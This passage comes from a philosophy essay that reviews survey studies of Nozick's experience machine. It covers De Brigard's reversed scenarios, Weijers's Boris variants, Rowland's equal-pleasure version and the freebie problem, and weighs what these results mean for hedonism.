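Respondents may also not fully accept the story, which philosophers call imaginative resistance. Doubts about Nozick's machine keep people out of it, but in De Brigard's survey disbelief would push people towards the machine. The students have to imagine that their actual lives, with their actual mothers in them, are simulated. A student who can't quite believe that her mother is a computer program might choose to stay because she still feels that leaving would mean losing her real family. The survey would then count her as choosing the machine, even though she cares very much about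 what is real.

### The people who left

About half of the students given the plain version chose to leave a life designed for their pleasure, full of everyone they knew, for a reality they knew nothing about. Rowland finds that reversed scenarios bias people towards the machine, which makes these students' choice stronger evidence that they value reality.

Carlsmith's objection strengthens this evidence. If the students who left also suspected that reality would be worse, they gave up some expected pleasure, which a pure hedonist wouldn't do. The plain version of De Brigard's survey contains some of the better evidence for Nozick's side, although the survey is usually, and rightly, treated as a problem for him.

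However, people might have other reasons to leave, even if they don't think that contact with reality makes a life better for the person living it. Mr. Smith mentions that the machine was for someone else, so a considerate person might give up the place. A real family may have been waiting outside for years. People might also be curious, or hear the words "go back to your real life" and feel that they belong there.

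With so few respondents, we also can't rule out that many had no strong preference. If every student in the plain version had tossed a coin, 13 out of 24 would be an ordinary result. Responses to the prison version show that students weren't all choosing at random, but not how strongly those in the plain version felt.

### Losing everyone you know

In *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011), the philosopher Basil Smith objected to the small groups in De Brigard's survey and the lack of information about how De Brigard had carried it out. His more interesting objection is that someone who leaves De Brigard's machine apparently loses all their friends and family, along with their place in society, whereas Nozick's question is much less clear about what happens to relationships. If people stay because they don't want to lose everybody they know, it may be misleading to attribute their choice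 to a general bias towards the status quo.

Weijers's slides apply this to De Brigard's versions. Going to prison means worse experiences and the loss of existing relationships, while going to Monaco means better experiences but the same loss. In the plain version, the experiences might be similar, and it's uncertain whether the same people will be there. The warning that life outside is completely different makes it much more likely that they won't be. This explanation fits the answers, including the lukewarm response to Monaco, about as well as status quo bias does.

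Smith surveyed a more varied group than De Brigard's, drawn from two countries and several settings and demographic groups. In his "Pretend Neutral" scenario, returning to reality meant starting life anew and forming new relationships. In that scenario, 71% stayed in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's version with the added warning. In a contrasting scenario, the people in your life are recreated for you in reality, so you don't lose anyone by leaving. Weijers notes that this scenario has the freebie problem, because reality comes with all the same people and experiences.

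In his 2013 paper, Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may significantly exaggerate the apparent status quo bias in De Brigard's results, but he thinks a non-negligible bias would remain. He also uses the 71% to defend surveys of students, since Smith's broad sample and De Brigard's undergraduates gave fairly similar answers. Weijers suggests that most of the 12-point difference could be due to Smith's extra emphasis on starting again.

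If that defence is right, and emphasising the need to start again adds most of 12 points, then it also gives Smith some support for his claim that relationships are driving the result. The similarity between the two figures isn't very informative in any case. De Brigard's 59% is compatible with a true figure from about 39% to 76%, so a broad sample could have given quite a different answer without showing that students are unusual.

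By 2018 Weijers seemed less confident. He put the effect of status quo bias at around 25%, with question marks on both sides of the number, and asked whether most or all of it might instead reflect a wish to keep relationships. He later tested this directly.

Even if Smith is right, it isn't obvious whether that helps hedonism. Losing everyone you know is painful, so a hedonist could stay in the machine for that reason alone. But some people would probably stay because they are loyal to particular friends, and as with the Trip to Reality, that is not a hedonist's motive.

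It also matters whether the friends are real. De Brigard's story says a computer program produces the person's experiences, which suggests that it produces the friends too, but as Carlsmith notes, the story never specifies whether the person is alone in the simulation. Someone with *The Matrix* in mind could imagine that their friends are real people connected to the same simulation. For them, leaving would bring true beliefs about the world, while staying would preserve real relationships. Both are forms of contact with reality, so it would be wrong to count their decision to stay as a preference for pleasure.

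### Whether a survey can settle it

Smith's most sweeping claim is that no survey can test the experience machine. People filling in a form don't feel the fear, grief or excitement they would feel if a stranger really appeared at the door with this news, and Smith thinks their answers are almost worthless without those feelings. He compares the case to psychological research on obedience and on helping strangers, which would be ruined if researchers merely asked people to pretend. He doesn't reject all surveys about thought experiments, because some thought experiments can be understood without much emotion.

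The comparison has some force, because people are often bad at predicting what they would do under pressure, and a real Mr. Smith would put them under a lot of it. De Brigard's survey would therefore be a poor guide to how many people would actually unplug.

Weijers (2012) replied to Smith in *We can test the experience machine*. According to Buscicchi, Weijers's main point is that distance from the decision is an advantage, because people who aren't in the grip of strong emotions are more likely to judge rationally. Buscicchi agrees, and says that these surveys are meant to examine the intuitions philosophers have relied on, not to predict behaviour in a real emergency. He gives a similar answer to the complaint that students don't represent humanity. The argument from the machine appeals to what reasonable people think, and students are a fair sample of reasonable people, even if not of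 everyone.

Professional philosophers don't seem to do much better. Buscicchi cites a study by Löhr (2018) in which philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the experience machine and were only slightly more consistent than laypeople. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers judging trolley problems were swayed as much as other academics by the order of the cases and by whether the wording stressed losses. So it would be hard to dismiss De Brigard's findings by saying he should have asked experts.

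Smith's objection also applies to Nozick's own argument. Nozick's readers aren't facing a real machine either, so if answers about an imagined machine are worthless, so is the refusal on which his argument depends. Someone who wants to keep the argument against hedonism can't use this objection to dismiss De Brigard's findings.

The reply from Weijers and Buscicchi works better when the question is which of two lives is better for a person, because calm reflection is a good way to judge that. But De Brigard's story ends with the question "What would you choose?" A student who stays because she couldn't bear to leave her sister has answered that question honestly without saying which life would be better for her.

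## Surveys that change who chooses, what is lost and how pleasure is delivered

Unlike De Brigard, Dan Weijers kept people outside the machine. He rewrote Nozick's scenario several times, each time trying to remove something that might distort the answers. By the last version, he was asking what would be best for a stranger named Boris rather than what respondents would choose.

### From Nozick's tank to Boris

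On 15 August 2012, Weijers handed out survey forms to four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read only one of seven scenarios. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, he reports that the marketing and philosophy students didn't differ significantly in their answers.

Given Nozick's 1974 scenario, 13 of 79 students (16%) chose the machine. Weijers then tidied up the story. In the new version the reader has already tried a machine, so she knows what it is like. Inside, she felt that she was making her own decisions and sometimes facing tough situations, although she wasn't really doing either, and her experiences were far more enjoyable and varied. About 34% chose this machine. (That figure is an estimate. It fits the significance tests that Weijers reports for the steps before and after this version, assuming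 that about 80 students answered it.)

When the offer went to Boris instead of the reader, 43 of 82 students (52%) thought he should accept.

The final version gives Boris an unusual past. He has just found out that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, switching back and forth without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones happened in reality. Now he has to pick one for the rest of his life. Either way he will live equally long, forget having chosen, and believe that he is in reality. Weijers told students to ignore the effects on everyone else, to assume that the machines always work perfectly, and to tick the best thing for Boris to do for himself. Of 77 students, 42 (55%) ticked the machine. (Rowland, who reprints the story, says that 82 people answered it, but the 54.5% he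 reports is 42 out of 77. The 82 seem to be the students who read the simpler story about Boris.)

| Version | Chose the machine | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original, for oneself | 16% | | |
| Tidied, for oneself | about 34% | about 18 points | 0.008 |
| Tidied, for a stranger | 52% | about 18 points | 0.015 |
| For a stranger who has lived half his life in the machine | 55% | 2 points | 0.457 |

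The p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least that large, in the expected direction, if changing the story made no difference. The half-and-half past was Weijers's most direct attempt to reduce status quo bias, because it leaves Boris with no single status quo to prefer, but it had almost no effect.

The half-and-half past had a larger effect in 2011, when Weijers ran a similar experiment on first-year philosophy and business students at Victoria University of Wellington. It raised support for the machine from 45 of 93 students (48%) to 75 of 124 (60%), with a p-value of 0.051. In his 2018 slides, Weijers gives steps of 16, 12 and 12 points, a total of 40. The 12 points for the half-and-half past match the 2011 results, not the 2012 ones, so the slides probably use the earlier data throughout. That would put acceptance of Nozick's original at about 20% in 2011. But the slides give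 a p-value of 0.025 for the half-and-half step, so they don't fully agree with the published paper.

The results from the two years are less inconsistent than they look. With groups of this size, the 2011 result is compatible with anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 25, and the 2012 result with anything from a fall of 13 to a rise of 18. Combining them gives a rise of about 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 18.

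Even so, we can't conclude that status quo bias accounts for about 8 points. Choosing for a stranger already removes much of the bias, since the reader's own life is no longer at stake, so the half-and-half past may have had little left to remove. It might have made a bigger difference if Weijers had introduced it while students were still choosing for themselves. But the half-and-half past also makes reality less attractive, because nearly all of Boris's bad experiences happened there. A hedonist would expect that to push people towards the machine even without status quo bias.

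The difference between people's choices for themselves and for a stranger is also hard to interpret. Choosing for a stranger removes the influence of people's attachment to their own lives, but also that of their families, ambitions and fear of the tank. Some respondents may care less about whether a stranger's life is real than about whether their own is. Others may have pictured a stranger who isn't doing very well.

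Weijers also changed what he told students about choice. In 2011 he said that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and in 2012 he said it only felt that way. Nozick thought people want their choices to be real, so the new wording should have put students off. Across the two stories about Boris, support for the machine was 55% with real decisions and 54% with fake ones. The true difference could be as large as about 10 points, but the students don't seem to have cared a great deal whether the decisions were real.

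### Why people refused

Tidying the scenario roughly doubled acceptance, and the reasons Weijers asked students to give for their choices suggest why. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused Nozick's original showed imaginative resistance, such as worrying that the machine would malfunction or wouldn't deliver the promised bliss. Another 10% showed what Weijers calls overactive imagination, adding frightening features that aren't in the story.

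Some of these answers may not be mistakes. Weijers counted students who called the machine "scary or unnatural" as having overactive imaginations, but the encyclopedia objects that the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing to plug in. Students who called it unnatural could have been agreeing with him, though clumsily.

Even if we exclude both groups, which removes about 29 of the 66 refusals, and keep all 13 acceptances, 37 of the remaining 50 students refuse, or 74%. This count is biased against Nozick, since some of the students who accepted presumably had bad reasons too. So the majority against his original machine doesn't depend on students who misread the story. The 74% is also not far from the about 66% who refused the tidied version.

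Weijers and Unger (2017), in *Deconstructive Replication*, turn this procedure into a general method: test a thought experiment, ask people to explain their answers, change whatever seems to be confusing them, and test it again. They classify at least 39% of the answers to Nozick's original as missing the point, and at least 23% of the answers to the tidied version.

When Weijers described the process to his wife, she said it sounded like "manipulating the scenario until you get the result you want". That's a fair objection. They propose judging a scenario by how many relevant explanations it produces, whichever option participants choose. They also suggest that researchers shouldn't sort the explanations from their own experiments. People are also often wrong about why they made a choice, so a student who mentions malfunctions may be uneasy about something else. Rewriting the scenario to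 remove the stated worry and asking again is a reasonable check, though it can't fully separate the effect of removing that worry from the effects of other changes.

### A split vote on Boris

Weijers concludes that his final scenario provides no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories. This follows if the question is what the vast majority of reasonable people think, since a 55–45 split gives neither side a vast majority.

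But choosing reality for Boris is more informative than choosing the machine. In the earlier model, a person refuses the machine when *r* + *s* > *p*, where *r* is the weight of reality, *s* the pull of the present situation and *p* the extra pleasure. For Boris, *s* should be close to zero. A student who picks reality for him must therefore give it more weight than all the extra pleasure. Of the 77 students, 35 did so, and they were judging what is best for Boris himself. A student who picks the machine shows only that *r* is smaller than *p*, which fits both a hedonist and somebody who thinks reality matters quite a lot.

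So the final scenario is worse for Nozick's claim about majorities than his original, but each refusal is better evidence against hedonism. Not all 35 refusals deserve full weight, because 11 of the 77 students gave Weijers uninformative explanations, and a few others may have doubted the machine or thought it undignified. Still, it is hard to see how hedonism could be obvious to people if nearly half of them pick the less pleasant life for a stranger's own good.

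In their slides on the freebie problem, Weijers and Nicholls propose a test that would make the judgement about well-being even more explicit. Respondents would read about two lives very different from their own. One person spent his whole life in a perfect machine and had very positive experiences overall, while the other lived in reality and had slightly positive ones. Respondents would rate how good each life was for the person living it, from 1 to 10, and could give both the same score.

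Weijers and Nicholls add that unless the vast majority favour the machine life, it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false. Weijers's earlier paper placed the burden of proof differently. By the newer standard, the 55% for Boris's machine would count against hedonism. The same survey result can therefore be inconclusive or count against hedonism, depending on which side needs the large majority. The newer standard has some merit, because hedonism implies that the happier life is better in every such case, and people who found the theory intuitive should mostly agree. However, a hedonist who thinks that conditioning has distorted our intuitions wouldn't accept it.

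### Losing friends and family

Basil Smith argued against De Brigard that people might stay in the machine to keep their relationships. In 2018, Weijers tested how much relationships matter to people who start outside the machine. He recruited 140 adults in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and checked that they were attentive.

In his story, each machine serves one person, so nobody inside it meets anyone real, a point De Brigard had left unclear. The user meets "enhanced versions" of their favourite people and amazing new ones, and life inside is free of illness and disability. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42% of respondents said they should accept a permanent place.

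Weijers gave another 101 people the same story, but added that all their family, friends and dependents had already decided to enter machines of their own and could no longer be contacted, either in reality or in a machine. This time 68% said they should accept. The 26-point increase is very unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval about 14 to 38 points).

Weijers says that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, since refusals fell from 58% to 32%. The percentages can't show that, because they measure how many people refused and not how strongly they felt. If someone values the machine's extra pleasure at 10 and reality at 11, losing her friends only has to reduce reality's value to 9 for her to choose the machine. If many people value the two almost equally, a modest loss of value could change many of their choices.

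The addition changes more than relationships. A reality without anyone you know would be lonely, so a hedonist has a new reason to leave it. If everybody you trust has chosen the machine, you might take that as a sign that it is a good choice. You also no longer need to feel guilty about abandoning them, which probably matters even though Weijers told people to ignore the effects on others.

*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) concludes from the same results that reality matters less than people do. This seems right if "reality" means the physical world, or being able to say that one isn't in a tank. But real relationships are a large part of what philosophers mean by contact with reality. In the original survey, 58% of people turned down enhanced copies of their loved ones, and many of them presumably wanted the originals. Once the originals are out of reach, a person can choose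 a fake relationship with her sister over none at all without thinking that the copy is just as good.

The 26-point increase therefore suggests that many people care more about particular people than about reality in general. It isn't evidence that they care only about the experience of having those people around.

More surprisingly, 32% still refused, even though this meant losing everyone they knew, missing out on the simulated versions, and living a less enjoyable life with ordinary health problems. Weijers asks how much of that 32% reflects a preference for reality itself, for new relationships with real people, or for familiar places, but his surveys can't separate these. New relationships and real places are both forms of contact with reality, so the answer matters less for hedonism than for Nozick's wider view.

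Weijers also imagines a case he didn't survey, in which every other human is gone. You can stay in familiar surroundings or enter a machine that simulates your old relationships, with equal pleasure either way. He expects people to choose the simulation. If he is right, that would count against the importance of reality, but it would also be awkward for hedonists, who shouldn't prefer one of two equally pleasant lives.

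Weijers also found that people in the original 2018 survey were more likely to accept if they were interested in virtual reality, had felt depressed in the past week, or scored higher on closed-mindedness, a measure that includes disliking questions with many possible answers. He warns that he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links could be flukes.

The depression result makes sense, since a depressed person has more pleasure to gain. The relationship results are harder to explain. When participants imagined having lost everyone to the machines, those with supportive and rewarding relationships were more likely to accept. Having more to miss might explain this, but it doesn't explain why the same pattern appeared in the original survey, where accepting meant leaving those relationships behind, when people's other answers about their lives were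 held fixed.

### A pill instead of a tank

In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested whether people object to the machine because it is so artificial and disruptive. In their short version of Nozick's story, 29% of people accepted the machine. When they replaced the machine with an experience pill, acceptance rose to 53%.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pill changes how a person feels, perhaps as amphetamines or cocaine might, without changing how they perceive the world. Somebody who takes it still has their actual job and friends, and still knows what is going on around them. The responses to the pill therefore may not be mainly evidence that people dislike tanks and electrodes, even though a pill is more familiar and nobody has to float in anything.

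People who take the pill might lose the fit between their feelings and their situation, which the encyclopedia calls "affective appropriateness". They could be delighted at a funeral, or as pleased by a failed project as by a successful one. A person could care a lot about contact with reality and still accept the pill, because most of that contact remains.

The two stories differ in both delivery and content, so we can't tell how much of the 24-point rise comes from each. A survey could isolate the effect of delivery by offering a pill that causes a complete, undetectable hallucination of a better life. If 53% accepted that too, the electrodes would account for the difference, but if only 29% did, the original refusals would look much more like a concern for reality.

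The 47% who declined the pill aren't evidence for that concern either. Some may want their happiness to be about something, which would be a problem for hedonism, but others probably associate pleasure pills with addiction and hangovers.

### Nothing but pleasure

The surveys so far may also overstate how many people are hedonists, because the machines they describe provide much more than pleasure. Boris's machine offers an unpredictable life with goals to strive for and occasional grief. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that someone might accept such a life for its variety, or for the chance to pursue truth, beauty or philosophy.

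Inglis's alternative, the Universal Pure Pleasure Machine, gives everyone pleasure and nothing else. She reports experimental evidence that people widely reject it.

That is a much worse result for hedonism than the vote on Boris, and it supports Inglis's point that people who accept an experience machine usually want more from it than pleasure. But we can't learn much from her scenario about the value of reality. Someone who believes that only experiences matter could reject it because endless undifferentiated pleasure leaves out the experiences of interesting thoughts, conversation and music, which Nozick's machine could supply. So the result is a problem for hedonism but mostly not for other mental-state theories, much like the example of Freud refusing painkillers.

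People may also think of universal pleasure as the end of civilisation, and judge it bad for the world without asking whether it is good for the individuals in it. (The subtitle of Inglis's paper is "Suicide or nirvana?") It is also about as large a departure from the status quo as anyone could design, so if status quo bias lowers acceptance of Nozick's machine, it should lower acceptance of universal pleasure even more. And pleasure with no content is difficult to imagine, so a hedonist could say that respondents were picturing something dull.

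### Memory and identity

For the machine to seem real, its user has to forget having entered it. Some philosophers have asked whether the person who wakes up inside would still be the same person. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide", and Bramble suggests that this might be literally true, because the machine may replace the user's consciousness with a different one. In that case a hedonist would have an excellent reason to refuse, because plugging in would end their own pleasure.

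Christopher Belshaw's version of the worry is stronger. Forgetting one afternoon is probably harmless, but an ordinary person who suddenly found herself climbing mountains with ease and writing like Proust would think it odd. To keep her from noticing, the machine would have to remove much of what she knows about herself. Belshaw therefore sees a conflict between providing exceptional experiences and preserving the person meant to enjoy them.

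The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both objections as imaginative resistance. Because the story is about what would be good for *you*, it implicitly stipulates that you survive, however technically difficult that would be. That seems right about what Nozick meant to ask. But it is less help in interpreting the survey results, because a respondent who suspects that she wouldn't survive will refuse for that reason, even if the story stipulates that she would. Her refusal is then no evidence that she values contact with reality.

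Weijers's final version partly addresses Belshaw's worry. Boris has already moved between the machine and reality many times and apparently remained the same person, and he forgets the choice whichever option he picks. The machine also gives him enjoyable and varied experiences without turning him into someone else. Belshaw's worry applies more to Nozick's own description, which lets people ask for any experience. It might explain part of the gap between the two sets of answers, but nobody has measured how much.

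### Asking philosophers

One response to these shifting answers, known as the expertise defence, is that first-year students and online workers are bad at thought experiments. On this view, trained philosophers are better at ignoring irrelevant details, so we should trust their judgements instead.

Löhr's 2018 study already counts against this, because it found philosophers only slightly more consistent than laypeople. Among the reasons people gave for choosing reality, Löhr found imaginative failures in 46% of the philosophers' answers and 39% of the laypeople's. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son", and another wrote that their girlfriend would be sad. These are good reasons for not entering the machine, but the question was about what would be good for the person entering it.

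Published arguments contain similar slips. In 2016, Bramble claimed that the machine couldn't supply the pleasures of love and friendship because artificial intelligence was too primitive in its language, expressions and gestures. The point about language is already out of date, and Nozick stipulates anyway that the machine can provide the experience of being loved.

Löhr's results don't settle whether philosophers have better intuitions in general. Horvath and Wiegmann call that question "anything but settled" in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, where they report a large online study of how irrelevant factors affect moral philosophers.

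The largest sample of philosophers comes from a 2020 survey in which PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy research, asked whether they would enter the experience machine. *Survey Results* reports that 77% of 1,642 respondents said no or leaned that way, 13% said yes or leaned that way, and the rest gave some other answer. The 13% is close to the 16% of Weijers's students who accepted the machine in Nozick's original scenario.

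The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the philosophers already knew the thought experiment. The survey didn't include the story, so they relied on whatever version they remembered, and many had probably learned it from a textbook as a refutation of hedonism.

"Would you enter?" also isn't a question about well-being. Even a hedonistic utilitarian, who thinks we should produce as much happiness as possible for everyone, might answer no. She could stay outside and persuade two other people to enter, which would add more happiness than entering herself.

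The survey question drafted in Daily Nous' *Input Sought on New Questions for Upcoming PhilPapers Survey of Philosophers* asked whether it is *rational* to enter, and in PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts* the organisers wonder whether they should have kept something like it. Asking about rationality would have ruled out people who would refuse only because the tank frightens them. But it can also be rational to stay outside for the sake of one's children, so this wording wouldn't have isolated well-being either. Weijers's question about the best thing for Boris to do for himself is better than both the draft and the final wording.

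### How much depends on the wording

Putting the results together gives a very wide range of answers to what philosophers have often treated as a single question:

| What people considered | Who answered | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| "Would you enter?", with no story (PhilPapers) | 1,642 philosophers | 13% |
| Nozick's 1974 machine (Weijers) | 79 students | 16% |
| A short version of the machine (Hindriks and Douven) | survey respondents | 29% |
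| A tidied machine, for oneself (Weijers) | students | about 34% |
| A private machine, for oneself (Weijers) | 140 US adults | 42% |
| A tidied machine, for a stranger (Weijers) | 82 students | 52% |
| An experience pill (Hindriks and Douven) | survey respondents | 53% |
| A machine, for a stranger with a half-and-half past (Weijers) | 77 students | 55% |
| A private machine, with everyone you know in their own (Weijers) | 101 US adults | 68% |

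The table gives only a rough ranking, because the respondents differ as well as the stories. The safest comparisons are between versions that the same researcher gave to similar groups. In those comparisons, changing who chooses, how pleasure arrives, or what happens to one's friends still shifted the results by 18 to 26 points.

Weijers's 2018 survey comes closest to a replication in a different population. Its private machine is much like his tidied machine of 2012, and he calls it basically a clean version of Nozick's original. 42% accepted it, compared with about 34% of students, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the promise of freedom from illness and disability could easily explain it.

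The table provides little evidence about differences between cultures, because most of the respondents whose backgrounds are known were students at an English-speaking university, adults in the United States, or professional philosophers. Even Smith's more varied sample covered only two countries. Attitudes may also change as virtual worlds become more familiar. Weijers found a link between interest in virtual reality and accepting the machine, which is weak evidence for such a change.

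Philosophers often keep thought experiments short to exclude irrelevant factors. Weijers argues in his work on intuitive biases that this backfires, because people unconsciously fill the gaps with details from their own experience, such as computers that crash. His argument is consistent with the rise in acceptance once he said more about the machine.

Some of the added detail sounds like advertising, though. Weijers describes the machine as a "roller-coaster ride of remarkable experiences", full of enhanced friends, and warns that anyone who declines will never get another offer. A writer who wanted the opposite result could have emphasized a real sister who would never hear from you again. Neither description is neutral, and it isn't obvious what a neutral one would be.

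The surveys are still informative even though wording affects the answers. People who cared only about pleasure and understood the offer would accept the machine in nearly every version, whoever was choosing and wherever their friends had gone, while people who put reality above any amount of pleasure would nearly always refuse. The answers look more like those of people who care about both and are often close to undecided, so that a change in the story can change their choice in either direction. An intuition that reality has some value can be widespread without being strong enough to win every time, so the variants don't justify the conclusion, which Stevenson attributes to hedonists, that there is no widespread intuition against their view. For each machine in the table, about a third or more of respondents refused, even when staying outside meant losing everybody.

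## Comparing equally pleasant lives, one real and one false

Most people who chose reality in the surveys so far gave up some pleasure for it, so their answers depend on how much they value each. Several philosophers have tried to isolate the value of reality by describing two lives that feel the same, only one of which is what it seems. They ask which life is better for the person living it, rather than whether anyone would plug in. A hedonist has to answer that neither is better.

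### The businessman, the novelist and Bill

Shelly Kagan's *Me and My Life* (1994) gives an example without a machine. A businessman dies contented, believing his family loves him, his community respects him and his company is a success. In fact his wife cheated on him, his children were nice to him so they could borrow the car, the community only pretended to respect him because he gave to charity, and his partner has embezzled so much that the company will soon go bankrupt. A second man has all the same experiences but is right about everything. Most people think the second man had the better life.

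In 2006 Roger Crisp made a similar comparison. In one life, a person writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. In the other, a person has exactly the same experiences inside an experience machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good, which, Crisp wrote, "is surely a claim from which most of us will recoil". This is quite a concession from Crisp, whom Rowland counts among the prominent hedonists.

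Lin gives the most careful version. Adam lives a good life of the kind available to people in Western countries. Bill has exactly the same experiences, but he has them in a machine. His mother, the only person who knew she was pregnant, died giving birth to him, and a robot plugged him in immediately. No human being ever meets him, looks after him or knows that he exists. The argument is then very short:

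1. Adam's life is better for Adam than Bill's life is for Bill.
2. If hedonism is true, Adam's life is not better for Adam than Bill's is for Bill.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

Lin thinks this comparison avoids most of the problems with Nozick's question. Neither man changes his life, so there is no status quo to prefer. The argument also makes no claim about what people want, so it doesn't need a premise linking what people want to what is good.

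The drawback is that the argument now depends entirely on premise 1, which, as Buscicchi points out, a confident hedonist will just deny. Lin replies that anyone who doubts the conclusion of any valid argument has a reason to doubt at least one of its premises. An argument can still give an undecided person a reason to reject hedonism even if it would never persuade a committed hedonist.

Premise 1 may also reflect bias. Adam's life is much like the reader's own, so readers may prefer it partly out of loyalty to the kind of life they already have. Lin presumably included the dead mother and the robot to make sure that nobody is neglecting Bill, but these details also make him sound pitiable before readers consider whether his experiences are real.

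### Boris again, with equal happiness

Rowland, who now publishes as Cosker-Rowland, tested a comparison of this kind on 81 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Rowland used Weijers's story about Boris, a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine, but removed the machine's advantage. In the revised story, half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and half in reality, and he will be exactly as happy whichever life he picks. Participants were also told that the machines are extraordinarily safe and that Boris will not go on living unless he makes a choice. As in the original, they had to tick the best thing for Boris to do for himself.

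Of the 81 participants, 73 (90%) ticked the real life. With a sample this size, the true figure could be from about 82% to 95%. Eight people ticked the machine, but seven of them wrote explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. That leaves one person who seems to have understood the story and preferred the machine.

The form had no box for "it makes no difference", which is what a convinced hedonist should say. Buscicchi calls this a damaging flaw. Stevenson similarly complains that the earlier surveys gave people no way to say that they didn't know or found the choice difficult.

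Rowland replies, in a footnote prompted by a referee, that very few people would have used the extra box. Only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference, and most participants wrote that reality matters in itself. Rowland adds that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two boxes. In that case, even if all eight machine answers came from such people, there would be only about 16 of them, and roughly 65 of the 81 participants (80%) would have actually preferred reality.

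The written explanations are decent evidence, although people who have just ticked a box tend to look for reasons to justify their choice. The even split is much weaker evidence. Someone who thinks the choice *probably* makes no difference has a small reason to tick reality, just in case, and no reason to tick the machine, so we should expect nearly all such people to be among the 73.

Rowland's two lives are also equally happy, but they don't feel exactly the same. Someone who believes that only experiences matter could still choose the real life because she expects its experiences to be more interesting. Rowland's result therefore bears more directly on hedonism than on other mental-state theories, whereas Lin's comparison is aimed at all mental-state theories.

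### Free reality

The small reason to tick "reality" leads to a larger objection, which Weijers and Nicholls call the freebie problem. It arises when two cases are the same except that one offers an extra good without giving anything up. They argue that anyone who isn't completely certain that only experiences matter should prefer the life that isn't a deception, in case something else matters too.

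Suppose someone is 95% sure that hedonism is true. She thinks there is a 5% chance that reality also matters, in which case it would be worth as much as 20 units of pleasure. Here is how she should value some lives:

| Life | If hedonism is true (95%) | If reality is worth 20 (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, 100 units of pleasure | 100 | 120 | 101 |
| Machine, 100 units of pleasure | 100 | 100 | 100 |
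| Machine, 102 units of pleasure | 102 | 102 | 102 |

When the pleasure is equal, the near-hedonist should choose the real life, even though she is nearly certain that being real adds nothing to its value. She would switch to the machine for 2 extra units of pleasure. If all 81 of Rowland's participants had been like her and had reasoned correctly, all 81 would have ticked reality. So would 81 people who were sure that reality is worth 20 units, or 500. A 90% majority therefore doesn't show how much people value reality.

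Buscicchi compares this to asking whether someone would rather have a house or the same house plus health insurance. Nearly everyone would take the insurance, which would show only that they don't think it is certain to be worthless. To find out whether they value it much, we could offer a choice between a large house and a medium-sized house with insurance.

Buscicchi also argues that if such comparisons refuted hedonism, they would refute every other theory of well-being too. On one such theory, a life goes well only to the extent that the person gets what they want. But nearly everyone would choose a life full of pleasure over one without any, even if people got everything they wanted in both. Similarly, if a theory lists seven goods, we can always compare two lives that are equal in those seven and add an eighth good to one of them. Repeating this would lead to the conclusion that everything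 is good for us, which Buscicchi finds absurd.

But the comparison wouldn't lead to that conclusion. If two lives differ only in whether the person owned an even number of spoons, hardly anyone will think that one is better. Weijers and Nicholls make an exception for extras that nobody could plausibly value, so even on their account the comparison separates serious candidates for what makes a life better from trivial differences like this one. Theories with only one good may also be too simple, in which case we should expect this test to count against all of them.

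A more basic reply on Lin's behalf is that the near-hedonist should *choose* the real life but, if asked which life *is* better, should answer that they are probably equal. Similarly, it makes sense to take a free raffle ticket without believing that you have won. Lin's premise is about which life is better, so the reasonableness of playing safe doesn't explain why so many people accept it. Weijers and Nicholls think that choosing a life and valuing it more highly are much the same thing in most cases, but the two differ in this one.

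Rowland's question was about what Boris should do, so it is more open to the objection. Still, it seems unlikely that most participants were hedonists hedging against a 5% chance of being wrong. People who have never studied theories of well-being don't usually reason that way, and most participants wrote that reality matters. Rowland's survey is fairly good evidence that people give reality *some* value, which is all Lin needs, but very poor evidence of how much.

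### Making people pay for it

To measure how much reality matters, we need a trade-off. Nozick's original machine has one, because refusing it means giving up bliss. Weijers and Nicholls joke in the title of their talk that his version has plenty of other problems, but lacking a trade-off isn't one of them.

Carlsmith agrees that choosing reality means giving up no pleasure in comparisons like Lin's, and suggests adding pleasure to the false life. If the real life still seems better after a substantial boost, reality must carry a good deal of weight. We could keep adding pleasure until the verdict flips, and the amount added would be the weight of reality measured in pleasure. In the earlier model, that amount is *r*, because someone with no attachment to either life stops preferring reality when *p* equals *r*. The near-hedonist in the table stops at 1 unit, while someone who is sure that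 reality is worth 20 units stops at 20.

The flipping point doesn't distinguish how much a person values reality from how confident she is that it has that value. A person who is certain that reality is worth 1 unit flips at the same point as a person who thinks there is a 5% chance that it is worth 20. This may not matter much for deciding how to treat them, but a good philosophy paper might change the second person's mind dramatically.

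We also have to decide how false the false life is. Carlsmith imagines a physicist in a machine who works passionately on the laws of her simulated world. The machine feeds her data that is fake even by the simulation's standards, and makes her misread it. Her theory is full of basic errors, and she is delighted with it. We can compare her with a real physicist who has discovered something, and suppose that the deluded one is 10% happier, or twice as happy. Carlsmith says he would often clearly prefer reality even if it meant giving up a moderate amount of pleasure, but he hesitates if it would leave him with something like permanent low-grade depression.

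Nobody seems to have run the whole series as a survey, but the two stories about Boris provide two of the results. 90% of Rowland's participants chose reality for him when it meant giving up no pleasure, and 45% of Weijers's students did when the machine's experiences were "vastly more enjoyable and varied". If the two groups were alike, about 45% of people value reality more than all the extra pleasure on offer, and another 45% would choose reality if it meant giving up no pleasure, but not if it meant giving up that much.

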